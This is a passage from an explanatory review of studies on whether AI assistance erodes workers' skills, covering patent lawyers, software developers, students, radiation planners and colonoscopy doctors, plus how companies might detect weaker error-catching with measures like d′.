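Participants understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own but much better than a stranger's. Writing took about 14 and a half minutes with the chatbot and nearly 25 without it, but checking the AI-assisted code took 30 seconds longer than checking their own. At that rate, people would have to go back to the code about 20 times to lose the ten minutes they had saved. Participants also missed more errors, overlooking one in five in the AI-assisted code and about one in nine in their own, which is harder to weigh against the time saved.

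The result applies to single short functions that participants had just finished. People also forget code they wrote themselves, so the gap between their own code and the chatbot's might shrink or grow over six months. Today's agents write far more code at a time than this chatbot did, which probably leaves developers closer to the bottom row of the table. Oertel and colleagues found that participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood less. They also cite an experiment in which students who had built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about its code than students who had used a chatbot.

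Asking developers whether they understand their code is a partial substitute for testing them. Those who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who answered gave the same rating for both pieces of code, so a survey would probably miss part of the gap.

Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who proposes checking every three months whether two engineers can explain each AI-written file among those that change most often. The engineers would have to do this without AI, since a current model can write a good explanation in seconds. The studies at Microsoft and at the firm that doubled its output included no such check, so their figures don't show whether teams still knew their programs as well as before or could no longer explain much of what they had merged.

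## Do workers keep their skills when the AI is switched off?

Few researchers have tested what professionals can still do without AI after using it in their ordinary work. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) have come closest, in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* They gave patent lawyers an AI writing tool for three months and then had them correct a document without it.

### Three months with patent lawyers

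The claims in a patent are the sentences that define what the inventor owns. If the draft of a patent for a bicycle lock says that the cable "must" be steel, a competitor may be free to sell the same lock with a nylon cable. Patent lawyers call such words "patent profanity" and look for them in one another's drafts.

The trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. About two-thirds of them, chosen at random, got InFlow, a tool that Google Labs was still developing. It could rewrite a passage, insert a new one, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The others kept using their usual software, without an AI writing tool. The fullest account of the tasks is a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026). The overall result for the last task comes from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

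| Planned date | Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (with tool, without) | Average effect of having the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Draft part of a patent | Tool group only | 70, 35 | +0.34 SD |
| Day 90 | Draft part of a harder one | Tool group only | 67, 31 | +0.38 SD |
| Day 90 | Correct a flawed draft | Nobody | 62, 29 | +0.32 SD |

The last task, *redlining*, tested unassisted performance. The lawyers marked corrections on a draft full of errors in substance and style, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. Two attorneys, drawn at random from six at a separate firm, graded each lawyer's work without knowing who had used the tool. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means wording a claim broadly enough to cover variations on the invention. The graders' marks correlated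 at only 0.47 to 0.59, so experts often disagreed about the same work. This disagreement makes a real effect harder to detect, but doesn't favour either group.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that lawyers with at least seven years' experience did 0.45 standard deviations better at redlining if they had spent three months with the AI tool. That would move a senior lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 67th percentile. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but those who had the tool got more high scores and more low ones.

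The juniors had gained more than the seniors on the drafts written with AI, so a law firm that graded only those drafts would have concluded that the tool helped its least experienced staff most. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

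### Seven lawyers in the comparison group

Autor's phrase is stronger than the evidence about juniors. Only 24 juniors completed the redlining, and just seven of those had worked without the tool. A rough calculation suggests that chance could shift the difference between the two groups by about 0.9 SD in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a benefit to juniors as large as the one for seniors, or an equally large harm. Seven people are also too few to establish how much junior lawyers' scores normally vary, so the finding of a wider spread also needs repeating. The result for seniors is firmer because 67 took part, though the same rough method still gives a margin of about 0.5 SD either side.

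"No average gain" is relative to juniors who spent the same three months working without the tool, and who were presumably learning from their jobs. If both groups learnt the same amount, the effect would be zero even though everybody had improved. The trial therefore found no sign that the tool slowed juniors' learning on average, which is a better result for law firms than most of the headlines suggested.

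The lawyers took no redlining test at the start, so we can't tell how much any individual lawyer improved. The researchers had planned one. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), called for participants to correct sample drafts in both rounds, three months apart.

A bigger gap is that InFlow helped lawyers write, while the unassisted test measured how well they corrected text. Park says the researchers chose redlining because it resembles the judgement work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. If so, the seniors had probably kept practising the tested skill. To test for deskilling, the researchers should have had the seniors write a patent without InFlow, since they had partly handed writing over to it.

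The seniors may also have learnt which mistakes to expect from AI, rather than better legal judgement. An AI system had written the flawed draft, and they had spent three months correcting AI's prose. That skill is useful in a firm that uses AI, but it might not help them with a colleague's draft.

Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven authors, and all the participating firms draft patents for Google. Blind grading protects the scores from most of the bias this could cause, and Google had little to gain from a disappointing result for juniors. But Google's interests did affect the design. According to the registration, the researchers made the tool group twice as large as the comparison group partly to meet Google's goals for gaining users, which is one reason so few juniors worked without the tool.

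### Learning something new with AI

The lawyers were using AI in a profession they already knew, whereas Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. In their experiment, which Anthropic published, 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code). Some, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it.

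Developers who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and the rest scored 67%, according to Riva and colleagues. That is a drop of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, though some accounts call it a 17% drop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the gap as 0.74 SD, which means that a typical developer who had learnt without AI outscored about 77% of those who had learnt with it. AI did not save a significant amount of time either, so these developers learnt less and got little in return. The study had only 52 participants, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Still, Anthropic sells AI to developers and has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the gap.

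Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students who had an AI assistant while learning later scored 0.27 SD higher than the others on a supervised test without it. Most of that gain was still there a week later. The students with AI had spent as long on the task as the others, but they spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. They were also more likely to break the rule against using AI in the test, and any cheating that the supervisors missed would have inflated the result.

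Lira (2025) found a similar benefit in writing. People who practised cover letters with an AI tool did better on a writing test the next day than people who practised alone. But in a second experiment, people who practised with the tool did no better than people who only looked at an AI-written letter they could not edit, so the benefit apparently came from seeing a good example.

People can also do better work with AI and learn nothing measurable from it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 BCG consultants who attempted data science tasks outside their expertise. Those who had ChatGPT, and some training in how to use it, scored higher than the others on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues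 compare it to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. A consultancy could reasonably put such people on data projects, as long as it knows that their work depends on the tool.

### Taking AI away after ten minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, withdrew the AI much sooner. They recruited 1,222 people online for three short experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

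People who had lost the AI solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions. But someone with AI could pass that check without knowing any fractions. Exclusions removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. A manager who judges employees' competence by their AI-assisted work could make the same mistake.

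In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone on easy fractions before anyone saw the AI, and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were now almost equal across the groups, and the gap in final scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% in the comparison group. The overall difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be chance. The researchers also asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant.

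| Use of the AI | Participants | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The whole shortfall was among people who had asked the AI for answers. All four groups had done about equally well on the first test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions to begin with. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who chose to copy may also have cared less about the task. The small group that ignored the AI did best, perhaps because they were unusually determined.

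People who copied answers missed the practice that the comparison group got. They may also have lost the will to try, since they had just watched a machine do the same work instantly and would be paid the same for a wrong answer as for a right one. Their slump isn't deskilling, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. An office whose AI assistant fails at noon might see a similar slump that afternoon, but that would be a poor measure of what the staff could do after a week without the assistant.

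### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People and task | Test without AI | Result for those who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Patent lawyers, drafting at work for three months | Correcting a draft | Better overall, no average gain for juniors |
| Shen and Tamkin | Developers, learning a library | Quiz on the library | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates, learning task | Supervised test, with a follow-up after a week | Better |
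| Wiles and colleagues | Consultants, unfamiliar data science | Technical questions | No clear difference |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Online participants, fractions for a few minutes | Three more fraction problems | Slightly worse |

One difference is how closely the test matched the work AI had been doing. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered the library the assistant had just handled for people, so it tested whatever they had skipped. The patent lawyers were tested on a related task that many of them had kept doing themselves. If Autor and colleagues had tested unassisted drafting, their result might have been less favourable.

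The length of a study affects what it can show about skills. A ten-minute session is long enough for someone to miss some practice but too short for an old skill to fade. Three months gave the lawyers time to learn from a tool's suggestions, but that is still a small part of a career. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 participants studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. That delay is longer than in most of this research, but participants used the AI only at the start.

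Experience probably matters too. An experienced lawyer can see why a suggested sentence is better and remember the reason, while a beginner may notice only that it sounds professional. Autor and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the developers, who were all new to the library. It doesn't fit the undergraduates, who were beginners and learnt more with AI, or the support agents, among whom newcomers gained the most speed. Differences between the tasks could explain these exceptions, but so could the small number of junior lawyers.

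The most consistent pattern is that people who ask the AI for explanations tend to do better without it later than people who ask for answers. Contractor and Reyes found the largest lasting gains among students who had the AI explain concepts, while students who had it write text for them lost their gains once they stopped using it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. But in both of these experiments and in Liu's, people chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain some of the pattern.

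Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning students to groups instead of letting them choose. Their trial, which Fan describes, compared two versions of a GPT-4 maths tutor with ordinary practice among about 1,000 high-school students. The standard version raised marks on practice problems by 48%, but students who had used it then did 17% worse than the comparison group in an exam without it. The second version, which gave hints and withheld solutions, raised practice marks by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam marks. Both versions used the same model and differed only in their instructions and restrictions. A company could make similar changes to an assistant it buys.

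The hints prevented most of the harm but produced no clear gain. Less help isn't always better, because some beginners need to be told what to do next. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also reviews, students who got only reflection questions revised their work 12% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who got a mixture of questions and direct advice. Another option is to let people do the work and have AI judge it. Kumar and colleagues tried this with 968 participants practising empathetic responses, whose skill improved by about 0.98 standard deviations.

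*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of help. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none, and then alone again. Average scores rose in all three groups, by 1.95 with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. That order fits the idea that people learn by struggling, but the difference between the highest and lowest gains could be due to chance.

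Fan concludes that whether people keep their skills seems to depend on how much of the thinking they do themselves, but that nobody has quite proved this. Researchers can randomly assign people a tool that gives hints, but can't make them think about the hints. Most of the studies are also small. Fan cites a review of 56 experiments in which only 21% had enough participants to detect the effects being tested.

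### Deskilling and never-skilling

Experienced staff and newcomers can both end up less skilled, but a company needs a different comparison for each group to detect it. Suppose the payroll company tests how quickly its support agents can diagnose a failed pay run without the assistant. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Before the assistant, or on joining | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced agent | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
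| New agent, learning with the assistant | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Earlier newcomers, who learnt without it | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |

The experienced agent has lost a skill, which is called deskilling, and comparing the agent's own two results is enough to show it. The same comparison would make the new agent look like a success, because the new agent improved by eight minutes. Only a comparison with the record of earlier newcomers shows that something is missing.

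The evidence that professionals lose established skills is mixed. Support agents kept their speed during outages, and senior patent lawyers who had used AI did better at redlining than those who hadn't. The evidence on doctors who perform colonoscopies points towards a loss. None of these studies covers the case that worries people most, in which someone hands over a task entirely for several years and then has to take it back.

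Experiments by Shen and Tamkin and by Bastani and colleagues show that AI can reduce what people learn in a session or a course. This makes never-skilling at work plausible but doesn't establish it, because a developer who learns less about a library on Monday may use it fifty more times that year and catch up. The only direct evidence from three months of professional work comes from the junior lawyers, who did about as well as their colleagues without the tool.

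Fan also describes data on 3.2 million interactions from an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problem AI could solve. Their results rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests. Other things may have changed in those years, but one would expect this split if students were practising less and handing in better work.

Interviews suggest how the change might happen in an office. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) collected accounts from junior software developers, most of whom said they learnt more shallowly with AI than they had by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, team conventions and overall design.

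This could be an improvement, because senior developers' time is expensive and the remaining questions are the ones where their tacit knowledge is most useful. But senior developers often discover from a small question about syntax that a junior has misunderstood the whole problem. The interviews can't show which effect is larger. The juniors also can't know how much they would have learnt without AI, which is the comparison that matters for never-skilling.

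### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

Tacit knowledge is especially hard to test because nobody can list all the correct answers. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied it in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* by spending a year with people who plan radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it, and mistakes are often irreversible.

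The study followed the first 12 months of routine use of an AI system at five sites of a North American hospital group. The researchers call the system RadPlan to protect the hospital's identity. RadPlan proposes an initial radiation dose plan, which clinicians then review and adjust. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design the dose plans) and 8 administrators. They took part in 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which they thought aloud.

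RadPlan was a success by the usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the charts that compare doses to tumours and healthy organs improved, and clinicians said they felt more confident. After a few months, though, one experienced specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Participants also reported accepting suggestions without knowing the reasons for them. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust".

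Interviews are a good way to find this kind of problem. A test can measure only what its designers thought to include, and in this field several different plans may be acceptable for one patient. In an interview, a specialist can say that they used to hesitate before approving a plan and no longer do. The payroll agent who felt uneasy about a failed pay run was relying on the same kind of feeling, and no ticketing system would record its absence. A hospital can also check the remark about approving too quickly by measuring how long clinicians spend on each plan and how often they change it.

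But Ehsan and colleagues' interviews can't establish their claim that manual skills atrophied, because people can misjudge their own skill. A specialist might feel rusty and still plan as well as ever, or feel confident despite having lost a lot of skill. Many clinicians had also at first expected AI to sideline or replace them, so they may have been quicker to notice harm. Approving a plan quickly could even be sensible if RadPlan's first attempts had become reliable.

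Partway through the year, the researchers also added a display of who had made each earlier decision about a patient's plan, when and why, because clinicians had asked for a better way to judge the AI's suggestions. Clinicians found the display useful, but the change means the study can't show exactly what would happen if a hospital introduced RadPlan and left it unchanged.

The specialists' worry and the patent lawyers' improvement are compatible. InFlow commented on and rewrote drafts that lawyers were working on, whereas RadPlan made the first plan itself and left people to review it. Someone who reviews a finished plan gets less practice at the decisions that went into it. The evidence also differs, since blind graders scored the lawyers, while the specialists were describing a feeling.

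A hospital could test that feeling directly by having specialists plan without the AI. Each specialist could plan five old cases by hand before the rollout and five similar cases a year later, and outside experts could grade all ten plans without knowing when each was made. An exercise held only at the end would give specialists useful practice and might alert some of them to a weakness, but a poor plan could be due to a lost skill, a difficult case or a specialist who had never been good at that kind of tumour. Even the full comparison would need some colleagues who had kept planning by hand, because a new treatment standard or a change in workload could also affect the grades over a year.

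## Would a company notice if its staff became worse at catching errors?

When an AI tool writes the first draft, employees spend less time producing work and more time checking it. Companies usually judge that checking by how many mistakes reviewers find, how many customers complain and how much work passes review. All three figures can stay the same or improve while reviewers get worse at catching errors.

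### Fewer recorded errors

Suppose a second agent at the payroll company reviews every reply before it goes out. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 contain a serious error. The reviewers catch 80% of these, or 16, and the other 4 reach customers. The company then brings in an assistant that makes only 10 serious errors per 1,000 replies, but the reviewers now catch only 60% of them.

| Per 1,000 replies | Before AI | With AI | With AI, if errors return to the old rate |
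|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors caught and recorded | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| Errors that reach customers | 4 | 4 | 8 |

At first customers are no worse off, since they still receive 4 bad replies. The manager sees recorded errors fall from 16 to 6 and may credit the assistant with the whole improvement. The weaker checking harms customers only if errors become more common again, perhaps because a tax office changes its rules and the assistant keeps applying the old ones. Twice as many errors then reach customers as before the company had AI. But the reviewers record only 12 errors, fewer than the original 16, so a manager watching that count would think quality had improved.

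The number of recorded errors depends on how many errors exist and what share reviewers catch, but the company sees only that number. Six recorded errors could mean that reviewers caught all 6 errors and none reached customers, or that they caught 30% of 20 errors and the other 14 reached customers.

Approval rates have the same flaw, because they can rise either when drafts improve or when reviewers stop reading them. If the reviewers also wrongly flag 20 sound replies in each period, they approve 96.4% of replies before the company adopts the assistant and 97.4% afterwards.

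Complaints are more useful because they come from errors that reviewers missed. If half of those errors lead to a complaint, the company gets 2 complaints per 1,000 replies both before and after the change. That steady rate looks reassuring, but an analyst could compare it with the number of errors reviewers caught. Reviewers used to catch 8 errors for every complaint and now catch 3, which suggests that checking has weakened.

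That comparison works only if customers keep reporting the same share of errors. In the BCG experiment, AI made even wrong recommendations more persuasive, so customers might notice fewer of the assistant's mistakes. If they reported a quarter of them instead of half, the company would get 1 complaint for every 6 errors caught, and most of the warning would disappear. Some complaints also arrive months late, such as those about a wrong tax threshold that nobody notices until the year ends.

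La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* that formal incident records contain only harms that somebody observed and reported. These records are therefore poorly suited to showing problems that build up gradually, such as the loss of professional skill.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

A company that knew exactly what share of errors its reviewers caught could still misjudge their ability, because anyone can catch more errors by flagging more work. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, therefore uses two measures. The *hit rate* is the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags.

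The theory combines them in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z-score converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. A reviewer who flags errors and sound work at the same rate has a d′ of 0. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling errors from sound work.

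Two reviewers each check 1,000 replies, of which 20 contain an error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% (z = 0.84) | 80% (z = 0.84) |
| Sound replies wrongly flagged | 49 of 980 | 196 of 980 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% (z = −1.65) | 20% (z = −0.84) |
| d′ | 2.49 | 1.68 |

Reviewers A and B catch the same number of errors, but B flags four times as many good replies to do so. If B flagged as few good replies as A does, B would catch only about half the errors.

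People can also catch fewer errors without becoming less able. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give a numerical illustration in which an organisation catches 99.3% of errors while its automated checker works. When the checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% if they accept a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% if they accept a 20% rate. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish errors from correct work, is about 0.86 in both cases, so they are equally able and differ only in how readily they flag work as wrong.

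The same could explain the fall from 80% to 60% at the payroll company. Reviewers who know that the assistant makes fewer errors have good reason to be less suspicious. If reviewer A became more trusting but no less able, A's hit rate could fall to 60% while the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 1.3%. A manager could probably reverse that by asking for stricter checks. If the false-alarm rate instead stayed at 5%, A's d′ would fall from 2.49 to 1.90. Asking A to be stricter would then produce more false alarms without restoring the lost ability.

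Measured by d′, agents in the Alibaba support trial filtered AI suggestions poorly. If rejecting a suggestion that didn't match the agent's final diagnosis counts as a hit, and rejecting one that did match counts as a false alarm, the top fifth of agents had a d′ of about 0.16 and the bottom fifth about 0.09, both close to guessing. These figures probably understate the agents' ability, because they may have ignored many correct suggestions when they already knew the answer.

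To calculate d′, a company has to know which items contained errors, including those everyone missed. Ordinary work rarely provides that information, so some organisations plant known errors. The measure also assumes that the evidence for sound and faulty items follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real work.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that people catch less after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

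*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with ones from the three months before AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change.

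Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before they began using AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) done without AI afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

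A hospital could easily have missed the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on days with AI, about 3 points more than on days without it in the same months. Anyone who compared only those two figures would have concluded that the AI was helping, although both were below the old rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already got used to working with it.

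### What else changed in Poland

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried.

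The patients differed too. Those seen without AI in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59 compared with 62), and more of them were men. Older patients and men are more likely to have adenomas, so the age difference would tend to lower the detection rate and the sex difference would tend to raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks unmeasured differences probably remain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation, since the first period began in September and the second ended in March.

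Detection rates have the same weakness as the payroll company's error count, because nobody knows how many patients really had an adenoma. The drop could mean that the doctors got worse at finding adenomas or that fewer patients had them. If 40% of patients had one in both periods, the doctors went from finding 71% of those patients to finding 56%. If the doctors' ability stayed the same, the share of patients with an adenoma would have had to fall from, say, 40% to about 32%.

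The results on AI days make other explanations harder to dismiss. An earlier trial found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted the old rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual rate on AI days was 25.3%. The doctors may have become less careful even with the AI running, but a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection on both kinds of day.

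Zhou thinks the lack of data on withdrawal time is important. Withdrawal time is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, and it can strongly affect how much the doctor finds. If doctors had started to rush, the centres could have corrected that much more easily than a loss of skill.

The study also included only 19 doctors, and a few of them account for much of the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though the difference between these declines could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their old rate, the overall rate after AI was introduced would have been about 26%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen when an unusually good period is followed by an ordinary one.

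The secondary outcomes did not clearly decline. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. The average for advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That goes a little too far, because advanced adenomas were so rare that the number found could have fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

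In their reply to published letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials to establish whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the drop is large enough to take seriously but the study gives little idea of how much of it AI caused.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which requires no laboratory analysis.

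| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. Afterwards, without the AI, neither group did clearly worse than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better, which is what would tend to happen by chance.

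The Norwegian result is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish one. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also didn't find more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

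The trial could have missed a moderate loss as well. Its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden some harm, because an average of almost a year and a half passed between the first and last phases. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The researchers counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so they would not have noticed if doctors had begun to miss smaller ones.

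A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and tracked adenoma detection for three years. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients from rooms with and without AI. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further, and the others showed no clear change. The follow-up was much longer than the Polish study's, but it also gave doctors more time to improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

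A rising detection rate can mislead if doctors find more trivial growths but fewer dangerous ones. According to a letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), doctors found large adenomas significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, so more patients with cancer may have been in the rooms without AI. A company that counts every error equally could be misled in the same way if its reviewers corrected more typing mistakes but missed more wrong payments.

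Together, the three studies suggest that a large, permanent loss of detection skill was unlikely over the periods they covered. They don't rule out a smaller loss, or a temporary one among people who alternate between working with and without AI.

### Lost skill, deference and inattention

Staff can miss errors because they no longer know how to recognise them, because they trust the tool over their own judgement, or because they aren't paying attention. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a company can't tell which one it needs just from seeing that staff catch a smaller share of errors.

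Bainbridge's argument about lost practice comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants that also deals with inattention. Once automation does the routine work, people mostly watch the machine, and they find it very hard to keep watching closely when almost nothing happens. Both arguments apply easily to someone who approves hundreds of good AI drafts in a row.

Skills may not all fade at the same speed. Margondai and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who flew with automation. The pilots' hands-on control of the aircraft held up fairly well, but their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next deteriorated. If office work is similar, a reviewer could still write a good reply unaided but be worse at noticing when something is wrong with a reply.

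Trusting the tool too much is called *automation bias*. People either miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, or follow advice that is wrong. According to Gan and Gan's summary of a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, experts do this too, and training and instructions had not prevented it. People can show automation bias without having lost any skill. The BCG consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4 had used it for only a few hours, and would presumably have done as well as their colleagues if the researchers had taken it away.

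Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that a better tool can make people less attentive. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly gave some a more accurate AI and others a less accurate one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. They hadn't had time to lose their skill, so they probably put in less effort.

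That result doesn't mean companies should buy worse tools. If an AI were right 99% of the time, a recruiter who always accepted its answers would do better than almost any recruiter who didn't. The danger is greatest when a tool is good enough to make people relax but still makes mistakes they could have caught.

A company could tell the three problems apart by checking how people perform under different conditions. The table shows what to expect if only one problem is present.

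| Problem | AI on, but wrong | AI off, ordinary work | AI off, announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People accept the AI's mistake | Normal performance | Normal performance |
| Inattention | People overlook the mistake | Worse, at least for a while | Near normal, because people concentrate |
| Lost skill | People can't recognise the mistake | Worse | Worse |

The problems probably occur together and make each other worse. Someone who defers to the AI for two years gets less practice at judging for themselves, and as their judgement weakens, they have more reason to defer.

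The Polish doctors belong in the middle column. They knew the AI was off and had no suggestions to follow, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They might still have picked up a habit of waiting for the AI to point something out. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks a change of habits is another possible explanation. The Norwegian results fit that view, since a habit should fade soon after the AI is gone, but they came from different doctors using a different device.

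Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a third account in a letter with the same title as the Polish study. They describe *skill reallocation*, in which people practise one part of a job less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to the rest. A doctor might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could improve care as long as the AI works, and is unsafe only if the hospital doesn't maintain the abilities it needs when the AI fails. The Polish study recorded nothing that could show whether doctors had shifted their effort this way.

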